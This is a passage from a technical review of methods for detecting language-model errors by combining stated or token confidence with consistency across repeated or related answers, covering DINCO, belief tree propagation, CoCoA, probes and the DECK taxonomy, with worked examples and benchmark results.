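Zhou and colleagues tested newer models by pairing logic problems from three benchmarks with logically equivalent versions and checking whether each model gave the same verdict on both. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave conflicting verdicts on 20.8% of the pairs, GPT-5.2 on 26.8% and DeepSeek Reasoner on 29.4%. If the two versions are equivalent, each conflicting pair contains at least one error, so at least 13% of all GPT-5.2's verdicts were wrong. Calculating this minimum doesn't require an answer key.

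These pairs would be a good starting point for the missing equal-confidence comparison. The benchmarks come with correct answers, and the method for building equivalent versions already exists. The only other data needed would be each model's confidence in its first verdict.

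## Combining consistency with confidence

Developers can set separate thresholds for confidence and consistency and accept only the answers that pass both. Merging the two scores into one is more flexible, because strong evidence from one can then make up for weak evidence from the other. Researchers have done this by averaging the scores, multiplying them, fitting a small classifier, and dividing the model's confidence in its answer by its total confidence in that answer and the alternatives.

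### Making one score from two

The formula for combining confidence and consistency can change how answers rank. Suppose answer A has a confidence of 0.95 and a consistency score of 0.40, while answer B has 0.65 on both. Averaging ranks A higher, 0.675 to 0.65, but multiplying ranks B higher, 0.42 to 0.38, because one low score pulls a product down further than an average. Which ranking is better depends on how often answers like A and answers like B are wrong, which a builder can learn only from graded answers.

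The spread of each signal also affects how much it influences the combined score. If a model's stated confidence always falls between 0.90 and 1.00 while sample agreement runs from 0 to 1, an equally weighted average ranks the answers almost entirely by agreement. Replacing each score with its rank among a few hundred ungraded answers gives the two signals equal influence, though that isn't necessarily the best weighting.

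| Method | Combined score | Labels needed to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | βO + (1 − β)S, for scores O and S and a weight β between 0 and 1 | None, if the builder fixes β in advance |
| Multiplying | Uncertainty from confidence × uncertainty from consistency | None |
| Dividing by rivals | Confidence in the answer ÷ total confidence in the answer and its rivals | None |
| Small classifier | A fitted function of both signals, such as a logistic regression | Graded answers, with enough errors to fit a weight for each signal |

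A common rule of thumb for regressions is to have about ten errors per fitted weight. With two signals and a model that is wrong 5% of the time, that means about 400 graded answers, plus more for testing. The other methods also need some labels in practice, because a builder needs them to choose a threshold with a known risk.

A fixed formula also assumes that higher confidence means a lower chance of error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found that this assumption can fail. In some cases, a higher answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with reasoning on. Averaging such a signal with consistency would make the ranking worse. A classifier could give the signal a negative weight, but only if it were refitted after reasoning was turned on.

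DINCO and belief tree propagation combine confidence with related questions. Most of the other methods below combine it with repeated answers to the same question, so they are much weaker evidence about what related questions add.

### Confidence in rival answers

DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence) combines a model's confidence, its answers to related questions and the agreement among its sampled answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, designed it to correct a bias they call suggestibility, in which a model that knows little about a topic becomes more confident in a claim because the prompt mentions it. For example, a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confident that he was born in 1990. At most one year can be right, so at least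 one of these numbers is too high.

The correction assumes that suggestibility multiplies the model's confidence in every rival answer to a question by about the same factor. Without that inflation, the confidences in a complete set of rivals would add up to 1. The actual total is an estimate of the factor, so dividing each confidence by it removes the inflation.

The model answers the question and then generates several rival answers. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable word sequences instead of just one, generates them efficiently. The model then judges each answer in a separate prompt, and P(True) gives its confidence. If the confidences are 0.9 for the original answer and 0.6 and 0.5 for two rivals, the total is 2.0 and the normalized confidence is 0.9/2.0 = 0.45. If they are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.05, the total is 0.85, and the confidence stays at 0.7 because totals below 1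 aren't normalized. This exception covers cases where the list of rivals doesn't include the answer the model favors.

The last step averages the normalized confidence with sample agreement. Suppose four of five repeated answers match the original. DINCO counts the original as one of the answers, so agreement is 5/6, or 0.83. The final score for the first example is then (0.45 + 0.83)/2 = 0.64.

Rivals that overlap would distort the total, so a language-inference model gives each rival a weight. The weight is low if other rivals mean the same thing, or if the rival doesn't contradict the original answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's examples include a question about what Carla keeps in her cello case in the Bond film The Living Daylights. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" with a P(True) of 1.00. But P(True) was also 1.00 for a bomb and for a stash of drugs, and 0.99 for a jar of pickles. The weights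 halved the contribution of the pickles, because another rival was a jar of pickled gherkins, and nearly removed that of "a secret weapon", which is compatible with a gun. The total was 5.91, and the normalized confidence was 0.17. The reference answer was a machine gun, so the correction lowered the confidence of an answer that many graders would accept. But the model was probably guessing, and a low score is reasonable for a guess even if it is close.

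The results below are for Wang and Stengel-Eskin's two main question sets, with 1,000 questions sampled from each. Token probability here means the probability of the whole answer.

| Signal | AUROC, TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | Calibration error | AUROC, SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.819 | 0.149 | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| P(True) | 0.817 | 0.240 | 0.644 | 0.547 |
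| Sample agreement | 0.785 | 0.236 | 0.750 | 0.220 |
| P(True) normalized by rivals | 0.853 | 0.171 | 0.729 | 0.164 |
| DINCO | 0.879 | 0.097 | 0.786 | 0.089 |
| DINCO without token probabilities | – | – | 0.605 | 0.161 |

DINCO was the best signal on TriviaQA, for both ranking and calibration. On SimpleQA it had by far the lowest calibration error, but token probability ranked the answers slightly better and needed no extra calls.

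The other settings show the same split between calibration and ranking. DINCO had a lower calibration error than every baseline in nine of ten settings. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, where its error was 0.177 and that of token probability was 0.104. Its ranking was clearly better than the best baseline's for the four small models on TriviaQA (by 0.027 to 0.060) and for Qwen3-32B on biomedical questions (by 0.021). In the other five settings, it was within 0.014 of the best baseline, higher in two and lower in three. For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, for example, DINCO reached 0.863 and P(True) alone reached 0.862.

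One would expect dividing down scores that were too high to improve calibration and change the ranking little. The better calibration helps a builder who has no graded answers and needs a confidence of 0.8 to mean a roughly 80% chance of being correct. A builder with graded answers can get the same benefit by recalibrating token probability, and then only the ranking matters.

The version without token probabilities is the weakest. It replaces P(True) with a stated percentage, and these percentages barely distinguish one answer from another. GPT-4.1 answered that Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït was Mufti of Tunisia for two years, when the correct answer is three. When asked separately about every whole number of years from 1 to 10, it gave 100% confidence for eight of them and 80% for the other two. On SimpleQA, averaging normalized stated confidence with sample agreement gave an AUROC of 0.605,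 compared with 0.750 for sample agreement alone. The equal average gave the poor signal as much weight as the good one, and most of the good signal's benefit was lost. A regression fitted to graded answers would have put little weight on the normalized confidence.

Asking about the rivals separately matters because a model that gives ten guesses and their probabilities in response to a single prompt can make the numbers add up without having consistent beliefs about the answers. That single-prompt method had an AUROC of 0.604 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. A similar method did much better in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, averaging 0.771 on free text, so performance probably depends heavily on the prompt and the model.

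#### Whether the extra calls explain the gain

DINCO's advantage over sample agreement could have come from extra computation, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. Sample agreement used ten samples, while DINCO used five samples and five rival answers. Judging the rivals made DINCO use 32% more computation. Sample agreement still did not match DINCO when given 100 samples, which took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO. The extra samples made almost no difference because they only estimate more precisely how often the model repeats its answer.

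DINCO worked about equally well when anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of its budget went to samples. It did worse at every budget tested when the whole budget went to either samples or rivals. This is good evidence that the related questions provided information that repeating the question could not. It is weaker evidence against token probability, which needed no extra calls and had an AUROC of 0.819.

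P(True) was so often at its maximum that even the strictest threshold accepted 24% of the wrong answers. Among the answers with a P(True) of 1, DINCO still tended to rank the right ones above the wrong ones. It also nearly eliminated ties, giving two randomly chosen answers different scores 99.8% of the time, compared with 83% for agreement over 100 samples and 67% for P(True). The obvious next test is whether normalized confidence still helps in a regression that includes both token probability and P(True).

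Two implementation details affect whether a builder can reproduce the gain. Removing the language-inference weights lowered DINCO's AUROC from 0.879 to 0.810, below that of token probability. Having the model generate and judge each rival in one conversation reduces the extra computation over sample agreement from 32% to 10%. This lowered AUROC by 0.013 to 0.045 on the four small models, and Gemma's AUROC fell below that of token probability (0.772 against 0.790).

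### Trees of related claims

DINCO takes every confidence score at face value before dividing it, whereas belief tree propagation uses labelled data to estimate how reliable a score is. The method, from *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), starts with a statement and has the model generate logically related claims. The model may split the statement into separate facts, write reasons for or against it, or correct it. To write corrections, the model turns the key fact into a question, samples five answers, and rewrites the statement to match each one. A language-inference model determines whether each reason or correction supports or contradicts the statement. The procedure then repeats for the new claims, up to a depth of two.

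The model gives most claims a P(True) score. Hou and colleagues interpreted these scores using the labelled statements in 120 generated biographies. Of the true statements, 65% scored at least 0.9, but so did 32% of the false ones. A score of 0.95 therefore only doubles the odds that a statement is true, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.67.

Suppose the model also gives 0.95 to a claim that contradicts the statement. If the statement is true, the claim must be false, and false claims score this high 32% of the time. If the statement is false, the method treats the claim as equally likely to be true or false, so the chance of such a high score is the average of the rates for true and false claims, 65% and 32%, which is 48.5%. The odds that the statement is true are multiplied by 0.32/0.485, and its probability falls from 0.67 to 0.57. A second contradicting claim with the same score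 lowers it to 0.47. DINCO's division would give 0.95/2.85 = 0.33 before averaging. The tree lowers the probability less because this model's high scores were weak evidence in the labelled data.

A tree can also catch conflicts that appear further down. In one example, GPT-3.5 was confident in a false statement about the historian Adiele Afigbo and in each of the facts that made it up. The conflict appeared only after the method generated corrected versions of his date of death, and the model gave confidences of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.88 to three versions that contradicted the original. But a vague statement can mislead the method. It lowered the score of a claim that Linux has limited adoption compared with Windows and macOS, because the model generated true reasons to think that Linux is widespread. Both views can be right, depending on whether the subject is personal computers or servers.

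The table gives AUROC for three sets of statements and two models. SelfCheckGPT is the repeated-sampling baseline, here with 20 samples.

| Statements | Model | P(True) | SelfCheckGPT | Belief tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | GPT-3.5 | 0.731 | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Biographies | Llama 3 8B | 0.710 | 0.770 | 0.740 |
| Science (FELM) | GPT-3.5 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.791 |
| Science (FELM) | Llama 3 8B | 0.761 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
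| Mixed facts (FactCheckGPT) | GPT-3.5 | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Mixed facts (FactCheckGPT) | Llama 3 8B | 0.719 | 0.725 | 0.739 |

The tree beat P(True) in all six rows, by 0.017 to 0.076, which is good evidence that the related claims carried information P(True) lacked. Against repeated sampling, it won three rows, tied one and lost both biography rows. The tree did better on scientific statements, perhaps because a scientific claim has more consequences to check than a person's date of birth.

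Other models had written most of these statements, so the test did not compare the tree with the probabilities a model gives its own words. Hou and colleagues made that comparison separately, with biographies that Llama 3 8B wrote and then judged. The tree's AUROC was 0.765, compared with 0.677 for P(True) and 0.705 for the probability of the sequence. But CCP, a more refined score based on token probabilities, nearly matched the tree's AUROC at 0.758. It also had the better area under the precision–recall curve (0.781 against 0.755), which emphasizes how many of the flagged claims are really errors.

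Most of the tree's gain on the science statements also came from corrections. Corrections alone gave GPT-3.5 an AUROC of 0.774, close to the full method's 0.791. Splitting statements into facts gave 0.679 and generating reasons gave 0.702, both worse than P(True) alone. Since the corrections come from sampling answers to a question about the key fact, much of the tree's benefit may come from sampling. The full tree beat each strategy used alone, so the other claims probably helped somewhat. Hou and colleagues say the tree's main limitation is that it takes a long time to run.

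*Consistency and confidence can also be combined when the related questions come from edits to an image.* In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read charts, combining signals raised AUROC from 0.788 to 0.906. The area under the risk–coverage curve improved much less, from 0.077 to 0.071, so the combination probably did more to reorder answers that a strict threshold would reject anyway than to remove errors from the most trusted ones.

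### Confidence with repeated answers

Several methods combine confidence with agreement among repeated answers, without asking related questions. BSDetector, from *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (2023), takes a weighted average of O and S, as shown in the table of formulas. O is the agreement between sampled answers and the answer being checked, and S comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a reply of "Correct" counts as 1, "Not sure" as 0.5 and "Incorrect" as 0.

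With a β of 0.6, an answer that every sample repeats but the model rates "Not sure" scores 0.80, while an answer that 70% of the samples repeat and the model rates "Correct" scores 0.82. BSDetector needs neither labels nor token probabilities, so it works with any provider. It can also score every sampled answer using the same samples, so the system can return the highest-scoring one. However, an error that every sample repeats gets the maximum score if the model also rates it "Correct".

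*CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) multiplies an uncertainty score from the answer's token probabilities, such as −log p, by the average dissimilarity between the answer and the sampled answers. The answer looks risky only if it is both improbable and unlike the samples.

The tests used base versions of three open models with seven to eight billion parameters. The measure is zero for rejecting answers at random and one for a perfect ranking, and it counts only the first 50% of rejections. The table shows the results when the model picked the most probable token at each step. The sampling column shows DegMat, a score that uses the average similarity among the samples and ignores token probabilities.

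| Task | Model | Token probability | Sampling | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.406 | 0.451 |
| Question answering | Mistral 7B | 0.475 | 0.423 | 0.509 |
| Question answering | Falcon 3 7B | 0.475 | 0.483 | 0.511 |
| Translation | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.399 | 0.302 | 0.519 |
| Translation | Mistral 7B | 0.383 | 0.305 | 0.497 |
| Translation | Falcon 3 7B | 0.356 | 0.353 | 0.505 |

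The product beat token probability alone in 53 of 54 comparisons, which covered three ways of scoring token probabilities, three models, three kinds of task and two ways of choosing the answer. The gains were larger for translation than for question answering. That makes sense because a translation can be worded in many ways, and the samples help separate doubt about wording from doubt about meaning, which adds less when answers are short.

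Multiplication worked better than addition in Vashurin and colleagues' tests, perhaps partly because of scale. The −log p of a long translation can easily be 20 or more, whereas the dissimilarity is at most 1, so a sum would mostly reflect −log p. But if every sample matches the answer perfectly, the dissimilarity is 0 and so is the product, whether the token probability was 0.5 or 0.99. This matters for strict risk targets because the formula discards the confidence signal for the answers a strict threshold would accept. Adding a small constant to the dissimilarity would avoid this, but the constant would have to be chosen.

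They also found that comparing the samples with the answer being checked works better than comparing the samples with one another. CoCoA needs no labels, but it does need token probabilities and several samples. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that CoCoA may need too much computation where response time is critical.

#### Asking the model to rank its own solutions

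Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, look for uncertainty that sample agreement misses. A model may reach the same answer in five solutions but be unable to decide which solution is best. Their method samples five solutions and has the model compare them in pairs. Each trial ranks the solutions using four comparisons, enough to link all five. After five trials, or 20 comparisons, the method measures how much the ranking changes between trials and adds this instability to the entropy of the five answers. A second version subtracts a measure of how evenly the model's preference is spread within each trial, because an even spread went with correct answers in mathematics.

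In tests of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, on eight benchmarks, the combined scores improved on answer entropy for most of the reasoning tasks. Performance was measured by the area under an accuracy–coverage curve, where higher is better. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the best of three combined scores beat answer entropy by 0.008 to 0.039, depending on the model. Gains were as large as 0.134 on smaller sets, but those results are noisier because the sets have so few problems (AIME, for example, has only 30 a year).

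On HotpotQA, which mostly tests factual recall, the combination did worse than answer entropy for the strongest models, by 0.097 for Claude and 0.046 for DeepSeek. A model's five solutions to a factual question tend to follow the same steps, so it had no real basis for preferring one, and its preferences were almost evenly spread whether the answer was right or wrong. The preferences were informative where the solutions differed, since replacing them with random ones on an arithmetic benchmark cut the average AUROC of ranking instability from 0.806 to 0.568.

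The study's AUROC figures don't measure error detection for a single answer, because Chaudhury and colleagues count a question as unreliable if any of the five samples is wrong. Samples that disagree can't all be right, so answer entropy detects every question with disagreement by definition. This helps to explain why its AUROC is 1.00 on several sets. The study also has no token-probability baseline, so it doesn't show whether 20 comparisons add anything to token probability.

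### Small classifiers

A fitted classifier can weight each signal by how well it predicts errors. Phillips and colleagues' small models gave many wrong answers with near-zero semantic entropy, so they added a second signal to try to separate those errors from the right answers. They trained a probe, a logistic regression on the model's internal state as it reads the prompt, to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. A second logistic regression then combined the probe's prediction with an entropy score.

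The better signal on TriviaQA depended on the model.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, semantic entropy | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.888 | 0.844 | +0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.884 | −0.071 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.750 | 0.823 | −0.073 |

The rank correlation between the two signals was between 0.34 (Gemma) and 0.54 (Qwen), so they could complement each other, but the correlation doesn't show that they do. The risk–coverage results are better evidence. Averaged over the four models, combining the signals improved the trade-off between risk and coverage in most pairings of entropy score and dataset, and achieved risks closer to the targets. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the combination also reduced risk below 15%, a level that entropy scores alone couldn't reach at any useful coverage.

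The exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest of the three datasets, where neither the probe nor the combination reliably brought the achieved risk closer to the target. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong.

The probe needs graded answers and access to the model's internal state, which rules out most commercial models. It uses only the prompt, so it predicts which questions the model will get wrong but can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Semantic entropy still requires several samples, but Phillips and colleagues also combined the probe with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no extra generation.

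They trained the combiner on the same questions as the probe, and they acknowledge that this makes the probe's scores somewhat more accurate in the combiner's training data than on new questions. A builder can avoid this by splitting the training questions into five parts and scoring each part with a probe trained on the other four. The builder then trains the combiner on those scores. The same precaution applies to any combination that includes a trained signal.

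*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier with more inputs. In this study, gpt-oss-20b graded 4,562 student answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, combined gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence, token probability and agreement over repeated gradings with the length of the student's answer and a measure of ambiguity. To measure ambiguity, Cong and colleagues grouped similar answers and calculated how mixed the human grades were in each group. If human graders marked half of the answers in a group correct, a new answer that resembles them is hard to grade. The random forest used human grades for 10% of the answers, about 456, and was tested on the other 90%.

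| Confidence score | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.218 |
| Stated confidence | 0.194 |
| Sample agreement | 0.186 |
| All three with answer length | 0.172 |
| All three with answer length and ambiguity | 0.138 |

Combining the model's own signals lowered the Brier score by 0.014 compared with sample agreement alone. Adding ambiguity, which is based on human grades of similar answers, lowered it by a further 0.034, so most of the gain came from information that the model's confidence and consistency don't contain. With the full combination, sending the least certain 40% of answers to a person raised accuracy on the rest from 0.704 to about 0.900. A builder whose users repeatedly ask similar questions could use past corrections in the same way.

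Fitted classifiers may not transfer to other kinds of questions. Althoubi combined six signals in a learned classifier and found no gain outside its training domain. A builder should therefore fit the combination on questions like those the system will receive.

Even within one domain, the second signal may get a weight close to zero. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured how stable image classifiers' predictions were under small changes to the picture, the visual counterpart of a close rewording. Adding this measure to a logistic regression on two confidence scores changed the result by only 0.001. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, stability had an AUROC of 0.508, no better than guessing, while the gap between the two highest class probabilities reached 0.773. These figures are rough because each run had only about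 15 errors in that group, but the confidence scores were clearly more informative than the stability check.

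## When consistency repeats confidence, and when both miss the error

A consistency check can fail to improve on confidence for two reasons. It may measure what confidence already measures, so the extra calls add no information. Or the model may give a wrong answer with high confidence and keep giving it, so neither signal flags the error. A builder who finds no added value needs to know which is happening, because a redundant check can be dropped, while errors that both signals miss call for a different source of information.

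### Why repeats estimate the token probability

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and gives that letter a probability of p. Each repeat at temperature 1 then produces the same letter with probability p. If S is the share of k independent repeats that match the answer being checked, then

expected value of S = p, and standard error of S = √(p(1 − p)/k).

With p = 0.8 and ten repeats, the standard error is 0.13, so one set of repeats might give 7 out of 10 and the next 9 out of 10. Halving the standard error takes 40 repeats.

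This calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Once p is known, the number of matching repeats varies only by chance, so a regression that already includes p in a suitable form should give S a weight of zero.

Sampling also does a poor job of separating the high match probabilities that matter for a strict threshold. Ten repeats all match about 90% of the time when each has a 0.99 chance of matching, and 35% of the time when each has a 0.9 chance. After ten matches out of ten, a builder can rule out only probabilities below about 0.74 with 95% confidence.

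At temperatures below 1, agreement also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. At temperature 0.5, the model squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so an answer at 0.8 with a single alternative at 0.2 is sampled 94% of the time. An answer at 0.5 with one equal alternative stays at 0.5, but an answer at 0.5 with five alternatives at 0.1 each rises to 0.83. Agreement still adds no new information if the provider returns the probabilities of the alternatives.

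Agreement across repeats no longer equals token probability when the model reasons before it answers, because the token probability then depends on the one chain of reasoning the model wrote, while repeats average over many chains. Suppose 60% of the chains lead to A and 40% to B, and every chain ends with a probability of 0.99 on its own conclusion. The token probability of the answer is 0.99 whichever chain the model writes, but only about 60% of repeats give A, so the repeats show uncertainty that the token probability misses. The two measures also differ for free-text answers, because repeats count different wordings of the same answer together, while token probability covers only one wording.

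When asked a related question, a model has some probability p′ of giving a reply that fits its original answer. If p′ is always close to p, as one would expect for a light rewording, asking ten related questions gives about as much information as asking the original question ten times. Related questions add information only if p′ varies among answers with the same p and tends to be lower for the wrong ones.

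Ding gives an example of p′ moving away from p. He gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini 48 graduate-level science questions, first with the options in their original order and then in two random orders, with 50 samples each time. The most common answer had the same content across the orders for only 56% of the questions with GPT-4.1 and 35% with GPT-4.1-mini. Part of the models' apparent confidence was therefore a preference for certain positions in the list, which repeated sampling in the original order could not reveal. But shuffling also seemed to make the smaller model less accurate, which makes a changed answer weaker evidence against the original. Its majority answers fell from 50% right to 29%, though the intervals overlapped.

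### A theory in which rewording recovers the model's own probability

In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) explain mathematically why agreement across rewordings can serve as a confidence score. In their method, a model rewords a multiple-choice question ten times, leaving the options unchanged, and answers each version with its most probable option. The score is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one.

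Their argument considers only two options, A and B. The last step of the model then reduces to one number, m, which is the margin by which it favors A. The probability it gives to A is

p = 1/(1 + e^−m).

Rewording the question adds random noise to the margin m, and the model answers A whenever the sum is above zero. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with mean 0 and scale 1, the chance of answering A is also 1/(1 + e^−m), because that formula is the distribution's cumulative curve. For example, a margin of 1.39 gives A a probability of 0.8, and the noise pushes the margin below zero 20% of the time, so we would expect eight out of ten rewordings to return A.

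Under these assumptions, agreement over rewordings recovers the model's own probability at the average of the rewordings, which may differ a little from its probability for the original wording. This is useful when a provider hides token probabilities, but when they are available, it suggests that rewordings are redundant. It also implies that rewording will rarely expose a confident error. With a margin of 5, the model gives A a probability of 0.993, and only about one rewording in 150 changes the answer.

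The assumption about scale is the weakest part. If the noise has scale s, agreement becomes 1/(1 + e^−(m/s)). For the answer at 0.8, that is 0.94 when s is 0.5 and 0.67 when s is 2. As long as s is the same for every question, this changes calibration and leaves the ranking alone. Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a model that samples its answers at random as well as receiving rewordings. They approximate agreement as

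0.5 + (p − 0.5)/s,

where s combines the noise from both sources. More noise pulls the score towards one half, which helps a model that is overconfident. The approximation holds only near one half, and for p = 0.8 and s = 0.5 it gives an impossible 1.1.

If the noise scale differs between questions, rewording can add information that confidence lacks. A model that has memorized one phrasing of a fact might often change its answer when the phrasing changes, even if it gave its original answer a high probability. Yang and colleagues plot the noise for Mistral-7B on one question set with one style of rewording and find it close to logistic. That is not enough to support the theory, which also requires the scale to be about 1 for every question.

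Their experiments don't settle whether rewording is redundant either. They compared the best style of rewording with the model's option probabilities for three small models on three sets of science questions. Rewording had the higher AUROC in all nine comparisons, by 0.036 to 0.130, while the option probabilities had the better Brier score in seven. But the two methods scored different answers. The rewording method scored the most common answer over the rewordings, which was right less often than the original answer in eight of the nine comparisons. For Mistral-7B on the harder ARC questions, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 60.2%. A reworded question that has lost its meaning produces scattered wrong answers. These are easy to detect, so they can raise AUROC without helping anyone screen the original answer. Wu and colleagues later found that paraphrases did slightly worse than plain repeats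 on all six of their benchmarks, which fits better with rewording being mostly redundant.

### Sorting answers by both signals

Sorting answers by both consistency and confidence makes it easier to see the errors that both miss. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) does this for Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It uses 500 questions from each of four datasets, which cover trivia (TriviaQA), questions chosen to provoke false answers (HaluEval), questions with no answer (SelfAware), and facts about popular and obscure subjects (PopQA).

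The study uses six scores based on agreement among five samples, five based on token probabilities (including P(True)), and four from judge models that rate the answer. For each kind, Chauhan picks the score with the highest AUROC and sets a threshold that maximizes the share of errors flagged minus the share of right answers flagged. The agreement and probability thresholds then divide the answers into the four cells of the DECK taxonomy: Drift, Entrenched, Confabulation and Knotted.

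The table shows the counts for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, with P(True) as the confidence score. Chauhan reports how many right and wrong answers each signal flagged and how often the two signals disagreed, and subtraction gives the counts in the table.

| Confidence | Agreement | Name for errors in this cell | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Entrenched | 35 | 202 | 15% |
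| High | Low | Drift | 23 | 29 | 44% |
| Low | High | Knotted | 28 | 35 | 44% |
| Low | Low | Confabulation | 119 | 29 | 80% |

Agreement added information beyond confidence here. Among the high-confidence answers, 15% of those with high agreement were wrong, compared with 44% of those with low agreement. The gap was about as large among low-confidence answers. Some of the gap may come from differences in confidence within these two wide bands, but P(True) is also a different quantity from the probability that repeated samples estimate, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

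The first row contains the errors that both signals miss. Llama-3-8B gave 35 of its 205 wrong answers with high agreement and high confidence, so a system that accepted only answers passing both thresholds would still be wrong on 15% of them. Stricter thresholds might lower that figure, but only if the 35 errors tend to score lower than the 202 right answers in the same row.

When agreement flags an error and token probability doesn't, or the reverse, the answer falls in the Drift or Knotted cell by definition. Chauhan therefore doesn't treat the disagreements found there as evidence that the cells correspond to real kinds of error, and relies instead on the judges and on labels that come with the questions.

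The evidence is mixed. For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, the judge alone caught 72% of the errors on which agreement and the judge differed (the Entrenched and Knotted cells). For GPT-4o on the same dataset, agreement alone caught 70% of such errors (the Confabulation cell). In the test with question labels, 87% of Llama-3-8B's answers about popular subjects fell in the cell with high agreement and high confidence. That test counted right answers as well as wrong ones, so the result may simply mean that the model knows popular subjects well.

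#### Results for stronger models and unanswerable questions

The table gives the best AUROC for each kind of score. The best scores were chosen using the same answers they were tested on, so the figures are slightly too high.

| Dataset | Model | Agreement | Token probability or P(True) | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.810 | 0.791 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.651 |
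| TriviaQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.655 | 0.670 | 0.627 |
| HaluEval | Llama-3-8B | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.704 |
| HaluEval | GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.582 | 0.579 |
| HaluEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.571 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.770 |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.744 |
| PopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.787 | 0.686 | 0.728 |
| SelfAware | Llama-3-8B | 0.587 | 0.502 | 0.578 |
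| SelfAware | GPT-4o | 0.499 | 0.483 | 0.528 |
| SelfAware | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.528 |

On TriviaQA, the range falls from 0.79–0.84 for Llama-3-8B to 0.65–0.68 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 80% of these questions correctly and Llama-3-8B 59%, so the stronger model had plausibly stopped making the hesitant errors that are easy to detect. DeCC's gain from sub-questions was also smallest for its strongest model. But signals don't always weaken as models improve. On PopQA, both agreement and token probability worked better for GPT-4o than for Llama-3-8B.

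On the unanswerable questions, every kind of score was close to chance. GPT-4o's P(True), which had an AUROC of 0.675 on TriviaQA, fell to 0.331, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Chauhan's explanation is that the models invent an answer, give it high probability and repeat it, and the judges also lack the knowledge to catch the error. Combining the scores didn't help, with AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.61. He recommends sending such questions to a refusal or a document search before any scoring.

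The explanation is reasonable, but two details of the experiment exaggerate the evidence for it. A program graded the replies by searching for phrases such as "I don't know", so it marked sensible replies with different wording as inventions. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the best agreement score was exact match, which was zero for every answer. Because the score never varied, all 500 answers fell on the same side of the threshold, the "high agreement" side. The scheme therefore labels about 71% of these two models' answers as Entrenched even though the chosen score detected no repetition.

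### Errors that survive every repeat

Tan and colleagues tested detectors on errors that a model repeats. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the answer was wrong and all 15 had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. They then built two test sets for each model and dataset, one using self-consistent errors and the other using errors that varied. Both sets had the same number of errors and were paired with the same number of right answers.

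The table shows AUROC averaged over four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions). The probes read the model's internal state.

| Detector | Errors repeated every time | Errors that varied |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
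| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy was the best detector without training for errors that varied across samples. For the repeated errors, it scored below 0.5 in six of the eight pairings of model and dataset and never above 0.54. This is almost inevitable given how the errors were selected. An error that appears in all 15 samples has an entropy near zero, while some right answers have a higher entropy, so those right answers look less trustworthy. Phillips and colleagues found the same problem, errors with near-zero entropy, in data that had not been selected for it.

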